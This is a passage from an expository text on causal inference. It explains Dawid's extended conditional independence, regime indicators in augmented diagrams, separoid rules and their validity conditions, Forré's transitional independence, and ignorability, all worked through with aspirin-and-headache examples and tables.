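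Constantinou and Dawid illustrate this with a useless treatment. There are two regimes, σ₀, in which everybody gets a placebo (T = 0), and σ₁, in which everybody gets the active treatment (T = 1). The outcome X has the same distribution in both, with an expected value of 1. They compare three functions of T:

| Function | Value at T = 0 | Value at T = 1 | Correct in σ₀ | Correct in σ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
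| w(T) = 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| k₀(T) = 1 − T | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| k₁(T) = T | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |

The function k₀ is a valid version of the expected value of X given T in σ₀, because its value is wrong only at T = 1, and T is never 1 there. Somebody who used k₀ in σ₁ would predict an outcome of 0 for every patient, when the true average is 1. Similarly, k₁ is valid in σ₁ but gives wrong predictions in σ₀. X is still independent of the regime given T, because the definition requires only that some function work in both regimes, and w does.

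With only these two regimes, the outcome would be independent of the regime given T even if the treatment worked. In the aspirin problem, a function with w(1) = 0.60 and w(0) = 0.40 is correct in both forced regimes, because only one of its values applies in each regime. So this independence doesn't mean that a treatment is useless. Constantinou and Dawid point out that their example satisfies a stronger statement, X ⊥⊥ (Σ, T), where Σ is the regime. This statement requires the same number for both treatments, so it fails in the aspirin problem, where the numbers are 0.60 and 0.40.

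The statement Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T is informative because both treatments can occur in the idle regime, so both values of w can be tested there. If nobody in that regime took aspirin, the records would not constrain w(1). The statement could still be true, but the records would not help predict what aspirin does. When Constantinou and Dawid estimate a treatment's effect from observational data, they therefore require each treatment to have a positive probability in the idle regime.

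Forré's later paper, *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021), tightens the definition by requiring a single conditional distribution of X given Z that works for every h, whereas Constantinou and Dawid allow a separate function for each h. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) describes the variables in this theory as families of random variables, one for each setting of the non-random inputs. Ordinary random variables and decision variables are both special cases.

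### Two older examples from statistics

Statisticians made statements of this form long before they applied them to causes. Suppose a woman counts her headaches in each of two months, and the counts are independent and Poisson with the same unknown mean θ. If she had three headaches in total, the chances that 3, 2, 1 or 0 of them fell in the first month are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, whatever θ is. Once we know the total, we learn nothing more about θ from how it divides between the months, so the total is called a *sufficient* statistic. If X is the pair of counts and S is their total, we can write this as X ⊥⊥ θ | S, even though θ has no distribution.

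Constantinou and Dawid took the requirement of a single function from the general definition of sufficiency, which Halmos and Savage published in 1949, and replaced the parameter with a regime. Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T therefore means that the treatment is sufficient for the regime. If an analyst has a list of treatments and outcomes and wants to know whether the patients chose their own treatments, the outcomes add no information once the treatments are known.

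An *ancillary* statistic has a distribution that doesn't depend on the parameter. If two thermometers measure an unknown temperature θ with normally distributed errors, the gap G between their readings depends on the errors but not on θ, so G ⊥⊥ θ. The corresponding statement about regimes is U ⊥⊥ F_T, which in the aspirin problem means that evening headaches are equally common whether or not anybody intervenes.

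### Reading an augmented diagram

An *augmented diagram* is a directed acyclic graph of chance variables with regime indicators added, usually as square nodes. The smallest useful one is F_T → T → Y. D-separation works as before, so the missing arrow from F_T to Y means that Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) gives the general rule that a missing arrow from a regime indicator to a variable means the variable's distribution, given its parents, is the same in every regime. If the arrow is present, that distribution may differ between regimes. The paper adds that researchers may leave out an arrow as an approximation if the plausible differences are too small to affect a clinical decision.

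Adding a regime indicator can distinguish graphs that would otherwise be equivalent, such as the two graphs of the fuel tank and its gauge. Let F_G be the regime indicator for the gauge. If the arrow runs from the tank to the gauge, the gauge is a collider between F_G and the tank, and the diagram implies that the tank's level is independent of F_G. If the arrow runs from the gauge to the tank, the diagram implies this independence only given the gauge's reading, so tampering with the gauge may change the level. Dawid observes that the reversed arrow now represents a different assumption. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) uses a regime indicator in the same way to restate causal relations as conditional independences.

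Dawid's larger example contains an *instrumental variable*, which is something associated with a treatment that can help to reveal the treatment's effect when other influences are hidden. In a headache version, Z is whether a household has a leaflet about aspirin, T is whether the sufferer takes it, Y is relief and U is the type of headache, which nobody records. The arrows are Z → T, U → T, U → Y, T → Y and F_T → T. The diagram stands for four statements:

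| Statement | Meaning for the leaflets |
|---|---|
| (Z, U) ⊥⊥ F_T | Leaflets and headache types have the same joint distribution whether people choose their treatment or somebody imposes it. |
| U ⊥⊥ Z given F_T | In every regime, leaflets are equally common among evening and morning headaches. |
| Y ⊥⊥ Z given (T, U, F_T) | Among headaches of the same type with the same treatment, having a leaflet makes no difference to relief. |
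| Y ⊥⊥ F_T given (T, U) | The chance of relief for each type and treatment is the same in every regime. |

These assumptions are enough to estimate the effect of aspirin if it adds the same amount, β, to the chance of relief for every type. Suppose β is 0.2, so aspirin raises the chance of relief from 0.2 to 0.4 for evening headaches and from 0.6 to 0.8 for morning ones. Half of all households have a leaflet. People with a leaflet take aspirin for all evening headaches and 30% of morning ones, while people without one take it for 60% of evening headaches and 10% of morning ones. Overall, people treat 80% of evening headaches and 20% of morning ones, as before. The recorded rate of relief is then 0.48 with aspirin and 0.52 without it, so aspirin appears to do harm.

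Comparing households with and without leaflets gives the right answer. People take aspirin for 65% of headaches in households with a leaflet and 35% in the others, and the relief rates are 53% and 47%. Since leaflets are unrelated to headache type and affect relief only through aspirin use, the 6-point gap in relief must come from the extra aspirin. Dividing it by the 30-point gap in aspirin use gives β = 0.2. This value also holds in the forced regimes, because the mix of headache types and the chance of relief for each type and treatment are the same there.

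The calculation assumes that each headache type is equally common in every regime, but it does not need the same assumption about leaflets, so Dawid calls Z ⊥⊥ F_T inessential. It does need the assumption of a constant effect. In the original aspirin problem, where aspirin adds 0.3 for evening headaches and 0.1 for morning ones, the same method would give 0.23 instead of the correct 0.20. Dawid notes that without some such assumption, data on binary variables generally yield only bounds on the effect.

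The four statements do not imply that leaflets persuade people to take aspirin, even though the diagram has an arrow from Z to T. Perhaps nobody reads the leaflets, and people who live near a pharmacy are more likely both to pick one up and to have aspirin at home. All four statements and the calculation would still hold, provided that living near a pharmacy is unrelated to headache type and affects relief only through aspirin. The diagram has a regime indicator for aspirin but none for leaflets, so it does not describe any regime in which somebody hands out leaflets or takes them away.

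Adding an indicator F_Z, with an arrow to Z but none to T, would turn Z → T into a causal claim. The claim would be that, for each type of headache, people take aspirin equally often whether they picked up the leaflet themselves or received it by post. This could be true if leaflets persuade people, but not if only the pharmacy matters, because posting leaflets to distant households would not supply them with aspirin.

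## When the rules of extended conditional independence are valid

An analyst working with an augmented diagram soon needs independence statements beyond those assumed explicitly. The leaflet diagram represents four statements, and the analyst derives others from them using general rules. The proofs of these rules for ordinary random variables do not automatically cover a regime indicator, which has no distribution. Constantinou and Dawid showed that most of the rules still hold, but they could prove one only under extra conditions.

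### Five rules and their mirror images

Dawid calls a relation of irrelevance a *separoid* if it obeys five rules:

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X ⊥⊥ Y given Z, then Y ⊥⊥ X given Z | If Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y. |
| Redundancy | X ⊥⊥ Y given Y | Learning Y a second time adds nothing. |
| Decomposition | If X ⊥⊥ Y given Z, then X ⊥⊥ W given Z | If Y is irrelevant, so is any part of it. |
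| Weak union | If X ⊥⊥ Y given Z, then X ⊥⊥ Y given (W, Z) | Learning part of an irrelevant Y does not make the rest relevant. |
| Contraction | If X ⊥⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥⊥ W given (Y, Z), then X ⊥⊥ (Y, W) given Z | If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant once Y is known, the two together are irrelevant. |

In decomposition and weak union, W is a function of Y, for example one member of a pair. In contraction, W can be any variable. For example, the leaflet diagram represents the assumptions that the chance of relief for each headache type and treatment is the same in every regime, and that within each regime leaflets make no difference to that chance. Contraction combines these into the single assumption that the chance is the same in every regime, with or without a leaflet.

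Ordinary independence and variation independence both obey all five rules. Extended conditional independence obeys the last four whenever X is a chance variable and any information about the regime is to the right of the ⊥⊥ sign.

Symmetry is restricted because swapping the two sides of Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T would put the regime indicator F_T on the left, where the definition allows only chance variables. Swapping is allowed if the statement conditions on the whole regime Σ. The statement X ⊥⊥ Y | (Z, Σ) means that X and Y are independent given Z within each regime, so the ordinary symmetry rule applies.

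Losing symmetry has a further cost. Among ordinary variables, every rule has a mirror image with left and right exchanged, and the proof is easy: swap the sides, apply the rule and swap back. With a regime indicator on the right, neither swap is available, so each mirror image needs its own proof. Constantinou and Dawid found such proofs for decomposition and contraction. The difficult case is the mirror image of weak union:

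If X ⊥⊥ (Y, Θ) | (Z, Φ) and W is a function of X, then X ⊥⊥ (Y, Θ) | (Z, W, Φ).

Here Θ and Φ together determine the regime, as before. The rule lets an analyst move a function of the left-hand variable into the conditioning set, as analysts often want to do. The leaflet diagram assumes that leaflets and headache types have the same joint distribution in every regime. This seems to imply that evening headaches are equally common in every regime among households with a leaflet, and with the earlier numbers it does. Half of all households have a leaflet, and a quarter of all headaches are evening headaches in such a household, so the share is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 in every regime.

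Conditional probabilities given W could not be defined as ratios like this one if W were a continuous measurement, such as the sufferer's exact temperature, because each value of W would have probability zero. Each regime could then have its own version of the conditional probabilities, but the rule requires a single function that is correct in all the regimes. Constantinou and Dawid left open whether the rule holds in full generality.

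They also offer a convention that restores symmetry by letting F_T ⊥⊥ Y | T mean the same as Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T. The convention doesn't remove the difficulty, because weak union for a statement with F_T on the left, once translated back, is the mirror image of weak union and needs the same extra conditions.

### Three conditions that are enough

The mirror rule holds if all the chance variables are discrete, because the argument about leaflets then works in general. For any regime σ,

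P_σ(X = x | y, z, w) = P_σ(X = x, W = w | y, z) / P_σ(W = w | y, z).

Since W is a function of X, the premise implies that the numerator and the denominator each depend only on z and the value of Φ, so their ratio does too. The denominator is positive whenever the values y, z and w can occur together. The proof works for any number of regimes.

A discrete set of regimes, meaning a finite or countable one, is also sufficient. Constantinou and Dawid invent a prior that gives each regime σ a positive probability π(σ). This makes the regime an ordinary random variable, and the joint probability of an event A and the regime σ is π(σ) × P_σ(A). They prove that an extended independence holds in the original problem exactly when the corresponding ordinary independence holds in the enlarged one. All five rules and their mirror images are therefore valid, because an analyst can translate the premises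 into ordinary independences, derive the conclusion and translate it back.

Nobody has to believe the prior. Take the aspirin problem, with its idle regime and two forced ones, and calculate the share of treated headaches that clear under two quite different priors:

| Prior for the idle regime, and for each forced one | Relief, evening headaches treated with aspirin | Relief, all headaches treated with aspirin |
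|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.98 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Relief is independent of the regime given treatment and type, so the middle column is the same under both priors. When only treatment is given, relief depends on the regime, so the last column changes with the prior, which sets the weights on the forced regime's 0.60 and the idle regime's 0.54.

Translating back to a statement about one regime σ requires π(σ) to be positive, because the proof restricts the enlarged problem to that regime and divides by π(σ). With a continuum of regimes, such as one for every dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, no prior can make every π(σ) positive. Under a uniform prior, an independence could fail at exactly 500 milligrams and still hold in the enlarged problem, because that dose has probability zero. This failure matters if 500 milligrams is the dose printed on the packet, since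 it is then the only dose the sufferer cares about.

The remaining condition allows both a continuum of regimes and continuous variables. It requires a *dominating* regime in each class of regimes that share a value of Φ. A regime dominates its class if every event with probability zero in it also has probability zero in the rest of the class. The proof splits the conclusion into a part about each regime by itself, where ordinary symmetry applies, and a part that compares regimes. For the second part, Constantinou and Dawid take the conditional probabilities from the dominating regime and use them for every regime in its class. These may be wrong for events that have probability zero in the dominating regime, but this doesn't matter because those events have probability zero throughout the class.

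In the aspirin problem, the idle regime dominates the two forced ones, because people with either type of headache sometimes take aspirin and sometimes do not. Neither forced regime dominates the other, because each forces a treatment that never occurs under the other. If people instead pour out a continuously varying dose in the idle regime, it does not dominate the regime that forces exactly 500 milligrams.

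### Comparing regimes two at a time

Constantinou and Dawid also define a weaker relation, *pairwise* extended conditional independence, which obeys the mirror rule without any of these conditions. It requires a function for each pair of regimes in a class, and the function may differ between pairs, whereas the stronger relation requires one function that works in every regime of the class. Two regimes always form a discrete set, so the argument with the prior applies to each pair.

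The two relations are equivalent if there is a dominating regime. Without one, the weaker relation can be nearly useless. Suppose that in the idle regime people measure out a liquid painkiller, so the dose varies continuously, and everybody's headache clears. Suppose also that each exact dose has a regime that forces it, and that nobody's headache clears in any of these forced regimes. The function "relief at every dose except d" is correct in both the idle regime and the regime that forces dose d, because the exact dose d has probability zero in the idle regime. The function "no relief" is correct in any two forced regimes. Relief is therefore pairwise independent of the regime given the dose.

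No single function works in all the regimes, because it would have to predict no relief at any dose to fit the forced regimes, but relief at almost every dose to fit the idle one. The unconditional rules are therefore little help to a decision-maker. If she trusted the pairwise statement and consulted the records, she would expect any dose to work, when in fact none would if she were made to take it.

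### One coin toss recorded three times

One tempting inference is not among the five rules:

from X ⊥⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥⊥ Z | Y, conclude X ⊥⊥ (Y, Z).

The premises X ⊥⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥⊥ Z | Y do not together imply X ⊥⊥ (Y, Z). Suppose X, Y and Z are three records of the same coin toss. Z determines X, so Y adds no information about X once Z is known, and the same is true with Y and Z exchanged. Both premises hold, yet either Y or Z alone determines X. *Transitional Conditional Independence* uses three copies of one variable to show that the inference fails even for ordinary random variables. Contraction does not apply here because one of its premises would be X ⊥⊥ Z, without Y in the conditioning set, which is false in this example.

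Forced treatments often produce such copies. If an analyst considers only the two forced regimes, the treatment T is a copy of the regime indicator F_T. Relief Y is then independent of F_T given T, as before, and also of T given F_T, since T is constant within each regime. Combining these two statements to infer Y ⊥⊥ (T, F_T) would lead to the false conclusion that aspirin makes no difference.

An idle regime in which both treatments occur makes the inference valid for this pair of variables. If both premises held, then

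P(Y | F_T = 1) = P(Y | T = 1, F_T = ∅) = P(Y | T = 0, F_T = ∅) = P(Y | F_T = 0).

The outer equalities follow from Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T, and the middle one follows from Y ⊥⊥ T | F_T. The middle equality is now a real claim about people who chose for themselves, and it would normally be false if aspirin worked.

Variation independence satisfies a weaker form of the inference, which Constantinou and Dawid list as a sixth rule. If X is independent of (Y, Z) given Y, and also given Z, then it is independent of (Y, Z) given the information Y and Z share. Two records of a coin toss share its result, so the rule implies only that the records add no information about X once we know how the coin landed. Probabilistic independence satisfies the sixth rule only under further conditions.

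### Reading diagrams that contain regime indicators

D-separation never leads to the false conclusion about aspirin. In the diagram F_T → T → Y, an arrow joins treatment to relief, so no conditioning set separates them and we cannot read Y ⊥⊥ T | F_T off the diagram. People add that statement because they know that forced regimes fix the treatment. The graphical relation obeys the tempting rule, provided Y and Z have no variables in common, but applying the rule to a mixture of graphical and numerical facts can lead to false conclusions.

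*Moralisation* is an equivalent test that some people find easier than tracing paths. To test whether Z separates X from Y, we keep only these variables and their ancestors, draw a line between any two parents of the same child, replace the arrows with plain lines and delete Z. If no path remains from X to Y, the diagram implies that X and Y are independent given Z.

In the leaflet diagram, leaflet, headache type and F_T are all parents of aspirin use, and none of the three has parents of its own. To check whether type is independent of F_T given leaflet, we keep only those three nodes. No lines join them, so the independence holds. To check whether type is independent of F_T given aspirin use, we must also keep aspirin use and draw a line between each pair of its parents. The line between type and F_T remains when we delete aspirin use, so the diagram doesn't imply independence. In this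 example, type does depend on F_T given aspirin use, since 80% of headaches treated with aspirin are evening headaches in the idle regime but only 50% are in the regime that forces aspirin on everybody.

The standard justification for both tests starts from the diagram's assumption that each chance variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. All the separations in the graph can then be deduced using the five rules. Constantinou and Dawid therefore regard their results as justifying the same tests on diagrams with regime indicators. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2016) collects the resulting restrictions. A deduction is valid if at least one of three conditions holds (the regimes are discrete, the chance variables are discrete, or there is a dominating regime) and no variable without a distribution appears on the left of any premise or conclusion.

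Intermediate steps in a proof may break the rule about the left-hand side, as they do when we derive the mirror rule for leaflets. We start from (leaflet, type) ⊥⊥ F_T and swap the sides to get F_T ⊥⊥ (leaflet, type). Weak union and decomposition then give F_T ⊥⊥ type | leaflet, and swapping back gives type ⊥⊥ F_T | leaflet. The two middle statements have no meaning in the original problem, but they are harmless because the fictitious prior gives them a meaning during the proof, and the conclusion doesn't refer to that prior.

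D-separation treats the two sides of an independence statement alike, so the reader has to enforce the restriction. If a diagram has indicators for aspirin and coffee, and every path between them passes through a collider, the indicators are d-separated. But whether an experimenter may combine the two interventions freely depends on which regimes exist, which the arrows do not show.

A conclusion also may not leave out any of the indicators. Given aspirin use, relief is d-separated from the aspirin indicator, but in the earlier example the chance of relief given aspirin also depended on coffee. Forré therefore uses a stricter graphical test, *id-separation*, which requires the conditioning set to block every path from X to Y and every path from X to any indicator. Relief fails this test given aspirin use alone, but passes if we condition on coffee drinking as well.

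Even a correctly derived statement implies only that some function fits every regime, and it may be impossible to tell from the records which function that is. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* gives an example, which we restate in medical terms. Physicians give each patient a dose exactly equal to a severity score, which averages zero, and the outcome is dose plus severity plus noise. If they gave everybody a dose of 3 instead, the average outcome would be 3. But because dose and severity are always equal in the records, "twice the dose plus noise" fits them just as well. An analyst who used that formula would predict 6, even after adjusting for severity. This error is possible even though the diagram's assumption that the outcome is independent of the regime given dose and severity is true.

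### Markov kernels and the open problem

Forré starts from a different object. A *Markov kernel* is a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each value of an input, without giving the input a distribution of its own. The chance of relief at each dose is a kernel, and so is the whole family of distributions P_σ, with the regime as its input. He defines X as *transitionally* independent of Y given Z if there is a single kernel Q such that, in every regime σ,

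P_σ(x, y, z) = Q(x | z) × P_σ(y, z).

This formula is for discrete variables; in general, an integral replaces the product. Since σ does not appear in Q, the statement always covers the regime as well as Y. To compare X and Y only within each regime, an analyst has to add the regime to the conditioning set.

Transitional independence is not symmetric, as a small version of one of Forré's examples shows. Suppose X is the result of spinning a coin whose bias is unknown, and Y is the result of tossing a separate, fair coin. Y is transitionally independent of X, because Y is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the bias is and however the other coin lands. But X is not transitionally independent of Y, because no single distribution for X is correct for every bias. Richardson, Evans, Robins and Shpitser (2023) instead use a symmetric relation, which counts two variables as independent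 if a condition of this kind holds in either direction. Forré objects that such a relation can hide which of the two variables responds to the input, but he also shows that for ordinary variables this information is not lost if the statement names the input explicitly.

Because symmetry does not hold in general, Forré proves left and right versions of the other rules separately. Most hold for any variables. The mirror image of weak union requires that a kernel for X and W can be split into a kernel for W and a kernel for X given W. This is always possible for real-valued variables, and the theorem then puts no condition on the regimes, so they can form a continuum with no dominating member. From these rules he proves that id-separation in a diagram implies transitional independence, for graphs without loops or hidden variables. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026)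 applies this theorem to prove a similar one for models drawn as graphs with two kinds of node. It describes the separate use of the left and right rules in Forré's proof as crucial, because symmetry generally fails for kernels.

The revised version of Forré's paper still describes the mirror rule as open in general under Constantinou and Dawid's weaker definition, but his theorem appears to settle that question too when the variables are real-valued. For a fixed value of Φ and each rational number q, their premise gives a function of Z that equals the probability of X ≤ q in every regime of the class. There are only countably many such functions, so the values of Z at which they fail to form a distribution function have probability zero in every regime. Everywhere else they define a single kernel for X given Z. Conditioning that kernel on W gives the function that the mirror rule requires.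 The argument does not extend to variables for which such kernels need not exist.

Other mathematicians have removed the probabilities. A *Markov category* is an abstract system of processes that can be chained together and whose outputs can be copied or discarded. Examples include Markov kernels and models that record only which outcomes are possible. As Forré recounts, Cho and Jacobs (2019) assume that every variable in such a system can be conditioned on, and prove symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction. Fritz (2020) drops the assumption and still obtains abstract versions of classical theorems about sufficient statistics. Fritz and Klingler (2023) restore the assumption and prove a d-separation theorem using a directional relation modelled on Forré's.

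| Relation | What the mirror rule or the graph theorem assumes | What a true statement provides |
|---|---|---|
| Extended | Discrete regimes, discrete chance variables or dominating regimes | A function for each quantity, correct in every regime of a class |
| Pairwise extended | Nothing further | A function for each quantity and each pair of regimes |
| Transitional | Chance variables whose kernels can be split, such as real-valued ones | One kernel for all regimes |
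| Fritz and Klingler's | Conditioning is possible on everything, inputs included | An abstract kernel, which need not involve probabilities |

If there are countably many regimes and the variables are real-valued, the extended and transitional relations are equivalent. Both are then also equivalent to ordinary independence under any prior that gives every regime a positive probability. The aspirin problem has three regimes, so an analyst reading its diagram will get the same answers from either definition.

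## What lets observed behaviour predict the result of an intervention

The rules of extended conditional independence let an analyst derive consequences from assumptions, but they do not justify the assumptions themselves. For example, they cannot establish the starting assumption Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T, which says that relief depends on the treatment and not on how the sufferer came to take it. Dawid mostly took such statements for granted in his earlier work. In 2021 he set out what would justify them, starting with the sufferer's judgement about which other headaches resemble hers.

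### Judging which headaches are alike

Suppose she can give aspirin to one large group of people and withhold it from another. To use the first group's results as her own P₁, the distribution of her outcome if she takes aspirin, she has to make two judgements. The first is that the people in the group are *exchangeable*, meaning that her joint probabilities for their outcomes would stay the same if any of them swapped places. The second is that the group would still be exchangeable if she took aspirin and joined it.

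Bruno de Finetti's theorem then lets her treat the outcomes as independent draws from one unknown distribution, provided she can imagine enlarging the group without limit. She can estimate that distribution from the group, and it applies to her too if she takes the aspirin. She can estimate P₀ from the untreated group in the same way. Dawid calls this *post-treatment exchangeability*.

Exchangeability depends on what she knows. If she knew which of the treated headaches were evening ones, she would expect them to last longer and could not treat them as interchangeable with the morning ones. She can do so if she doesn't know the type of any of them. She could also use her own past headaches for comparison instead of other people's, and the two might give different figures. Dawid concludes that there is no "objective" P₁ to discover. This need not worry a decision-maker, who wants a forecast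 for one headache and can use the more similar group if it contains enough cases.

The decision-maker usually has records of a single group of people, some of whom took aspirin. She may still regard everyone, herself included, as alike before treatment. Their outcomes would then be exchangeable if everyone took aspirin, and also if no one did. This is *pre-treatment exchangeability*. Dawid also assumes that the distribution of one person's outcome does not depend on what other people take. This assumption fails for vaccines, which also protect other people, but seems safe for aspirin.

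Pre-treatment exchangeability would be enough if an experimenter named the two groups in advance and then treated them as planned, but not if people decide for themselves whether to be treated, because their decisions may be evidence about their headaches.

### The treatment a case was selected for

Dawid therefore separates selecting a treatment from applying it. The *intention-to-treat variable* T* is the treatment that somebody, perhaps the patient, has selected for a case. The patient normally then takes it, but someone could intervene first, so we can ask how likely relief would be for a person who was about to take aspirin if somebody stopped her. As with his hypothetical distributions, Dawid denies that this is a counterfactual, because nobody has taken anything yet. T* is settled before any intervention, so its distribution cannot depend on whether or how someone intervenes (T* ⊥⊥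 F_T).

In the aspirin problem, suppose now that people choose aspirin for 90% of evening headaches and 10% of morning ones. They then choose it for half of all headaches, and 90% of those are evening headaches. The chances of relief are:

| Selected treatment | Somebody imposes aspirin | Somebody imposes no aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin (90% evening headaches) | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| No aspirin (10% evening headaches) | 0.68 | 0.56 |
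| All cases | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The first figure, for example, is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7. Aspirin helps in both rows. But if people do as they intended, the records contain only the top left and middle right figures, which show relief in 0.52 of treated cases and 0.56 of untreated ones. Aspirin then looks slightly harmful, although making everybody take it would raise the rate of relief from 0.40 to 0.60.

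*Ignorability* is the condition that rules this out. It requires

Y ⊥⊥ T* | F_T = t, for t = 0 and t = 1,

so that once somebody has fixed the applied treatment, the intended one carries no information about relief. In the table, the first two figures in each column would have to be equal. Here they are 0.52 and 0.68 in one column and 0.24 and 0.56 in the other. Users of potential outcomes have a matching condition, that T is independent of Y₁ and, separately, of Y₀. Some of them require that T is independent of the pair, which has no counterpart in Dawid's model and which, he argues, applications do not need.

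We cannot test ignorability with the data. In another population, the chance of relief could be 0.52 with aspirin and 0.56 without it, whatever people had intended. Ignorability would hold there and aspirin would do harm, yet the treated and untreated cases would have the same rates of relief as before. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because every new case belongs to one of the two cells that the records already cover.

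Recording the type of headache would make ignorability harder to believe, but would not refute it. Suppose aspirin clears half of evening headaches, whether or not people intended to take it. For ignorability to hold, the morning headaches that people left untreated would have to clear only about 52% of the time with aspirin, although the ones they treated cleared 70% of the time. That would be a strange coincidence, but the data can't rule it out because nobody took aspirin for those untreated headaches. An experimenter could test ignorability by asking each sufferer what she was about to do and then tossing a coin to decide whether she takes aspirin. This would provide data on all four combinations of intention and treatment, but the data would no longer be purely observational.

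### From ignorability to the regime indicator

The applied treatment T can now be defined in all three regimes. It equals F_T if somebody forces a treatment and T* if nobody intervenes. Dawid needs one further assumption to connect the regimes, which he calls *distributional consistency*:

P(Y | T = t, F_T = ∅) = P(Y | T* = t, F_T = t).

The assumption is that, among people who select treatment t, outcomes have the same distribution whether those people take it undisturbed or are made to take it. This is weaker than the consistency assumption for potential outcomes, because it equates two distributions, not each individual's outcomes.

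Observed behaviour can still fail to predict the result of an intervention. The tablets a clinic hands out may be stronger than the ones people buy, or being told to take a tablet may make a headache worse. For body mass index, the result of an intervention has no definite value until somebody specifies the intervention, and Dawid leaves such variables aside.

With these assumptions, the proof that ignorability implies Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T takes three steps:

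P(Y | T = 1, F_T = ∅)
= P(Y | T* = 1, F_T = 1), by distributional consistency
= P(Y | F_T = 1), by ignorability
= P(Y | T = 1, F_T = 1), because T is always 1 when F_T = 1.

So one distribution of relief given T = 1 is correct both in the idle regime and in the regime that forces aspirin. In the third regime T is never 1, so any distribution is correct there. The same steps work for T = 0, which gives the single function that extended conditional independence requires. The proof assumes that some people were going to take aspirin and some were not. Dawid warns against a quicker proof from the rules alone, because it would rely on an inference that the example of three records of one coin toss shows to be invalid.

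Conversely, given distributional consistency, Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T implies ignorability. If Y ⊥⊥ F_T | T holds, the people who were going to take aspirin have the same chance of relief under forced aspirin as everybody does. The chance for everybody is a weighted average of the chances for those who were going to take it and those who were not, so the two groups must have the same chance, as ignorability requires.

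T* is also the additional variable that Richardson and Robins wanted in the case of the fraudulent supplement trial. The users were healthier to begin with, so ignorability fails. The trial still agrees with the survey, so distributional consistency must fail too, as we would expect if the two measure cholesterol differently.

### Adjusting for headache type

Even if ignorability is unbelievable for headaches in general, it may be plausible among headaches of the same type. Dawid calls a variable U a *sufficient covariate* if

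U ⊥⊥ F_T and Y ⊥⊥ F_T | (U, T).

In other words, the mix of types is the same in every regime, and so is the chance of relief for each type and treatment. The second condition follows from ignorability within each type, by the same three steps as before.

Both conditions hold in the aspirin problem. For 1,000 headaches, the records would look like this:

| Headaches that cleared | Evening | Morning | All |
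|---|---|---|---|
| With aspirin | 225 of 450 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| Without aspirin | 10 of 50 (20%) | 270 of 450 (60%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |

To recover the hypothetical distributions, the analyst averages the rates for the two types, using each type's share of all headaches as its weight:

P(Y | F_T = t) = Σ_u P(Y | U = u, T = t, F_T = ∅) × P(U = u | F_T = ∅).

The first condition lets her take the share of evening headaches from the idle regime, and the second lets her take the chances of relief from it. Since half of all headaches occur in the evening, the overall chance of relief is 0.60 with aspirin and 0.40 without, as in the forced regimes. The raw figure of 0.52 was wrong because it gave evening headaches a weight of 0.9, their share among treated cases.

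The formula also needs *positivity*, which means that every type that occurs must sometimes get each treatment in the records. If people took aspirin for every evening headache, there would be no data on how often those headaches are relieved without it. The chance of relief without aspirin could then be anything from 0.30 to 0.80, so the sufferer could not tell whether 0.60 was an improvement. Estimates are also imprecise when a type rarely gets one of the treatments. In the table, the evening relief rate of 20% makes up half the weight in the "no aspirin" figure, but it comes from only 50 untreated headaches and has a standard error of almost six percentage points.

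The condition U ⊥⊥ F_T excludes variables that the treatment affects. Suppose aspirin works entirely by reducing inflammation, and an analyst adjusts for inflammation measured half an hour after the treatment decision. People with equal inflammation do equally well with or without aspirin, so the adjusted effect is zero. The chance of relief for each level of inflammation and each treatment may well be the same in every regime, but the adjusted effect is still wrong because aspirin changes how common each level is.

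Real studies may have dozens of covariates, and few cases will match on all of them. Dawid's overview describes a shortcut. If the full list U is a sufficient covariate, then so is any summary V of it for which

T ⊥⊥ U | (V, F_T = ∅),

meaning that people's choices in the records depend on U only through V. One such summary is the *propensity score*, the probability of treatment given U. If there were twelve kinds of headache, of which people treated six 90% of the time and the other six 10% of the time, the analyst could adjust for two groups instead of twelve. The shortcut helps only with the arithmetic. It does nothing for a list that leaves out something important, and Dawid adds in a footnote that it may be less useful than it first appears.

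### Which variables need an intervention

With more variables, it is natural to draw a graph that fits the records and attach a regime indicator to each treatment. Dawid objects that a graph of what happens when nobody intervenes does not, by itself, imply anything about what happens when somebody does. His general theorem gives assumptions under which such a graph can be used to predict the result of an intervention.

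Put the variables in an order in which parents come before their children. Let X₁, …, X_k be the ones that somebody might set, each with an indicator F_i and an intended value X_i*. As before, X_i equals X_i* if F_i is idle, and otherwise the value that F_i imposes. For each i there are two assumptions:

- **Interventions do not affect the past.** Everything settled before X_i takes its value, including the intention X_i*, is independent of F_i and all later indicators, given the earlier indicators.
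- **Interventions are ignorable for the future.** Everything after X_i is independent of the intentions and indicators up to i, given the actual values of all variables up to and including X_i, and the later indicators.

If the graph correctly represents the independences in the idle regime and these assumptions hold, the analyst may add an arrow from each F_i to X_i and read extended conditional independences off the new graph. The proof shows that each variable that nobody sets has the same distribution in every regime, given all the variables before it. In the idle regime this distribution depends only on the variable's parents, so the same is true in the other regimes.

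Two graphs that fit the same records can differ in whether they meet these assumptions, as with the fuel tank and its gauge. If the arrow runs from relief to treatment, the first assumption requires that imposing aspirin leaves the rate of relief unchanged. If aspirin works, this assumption is false, and the analyst should not augment that graph.

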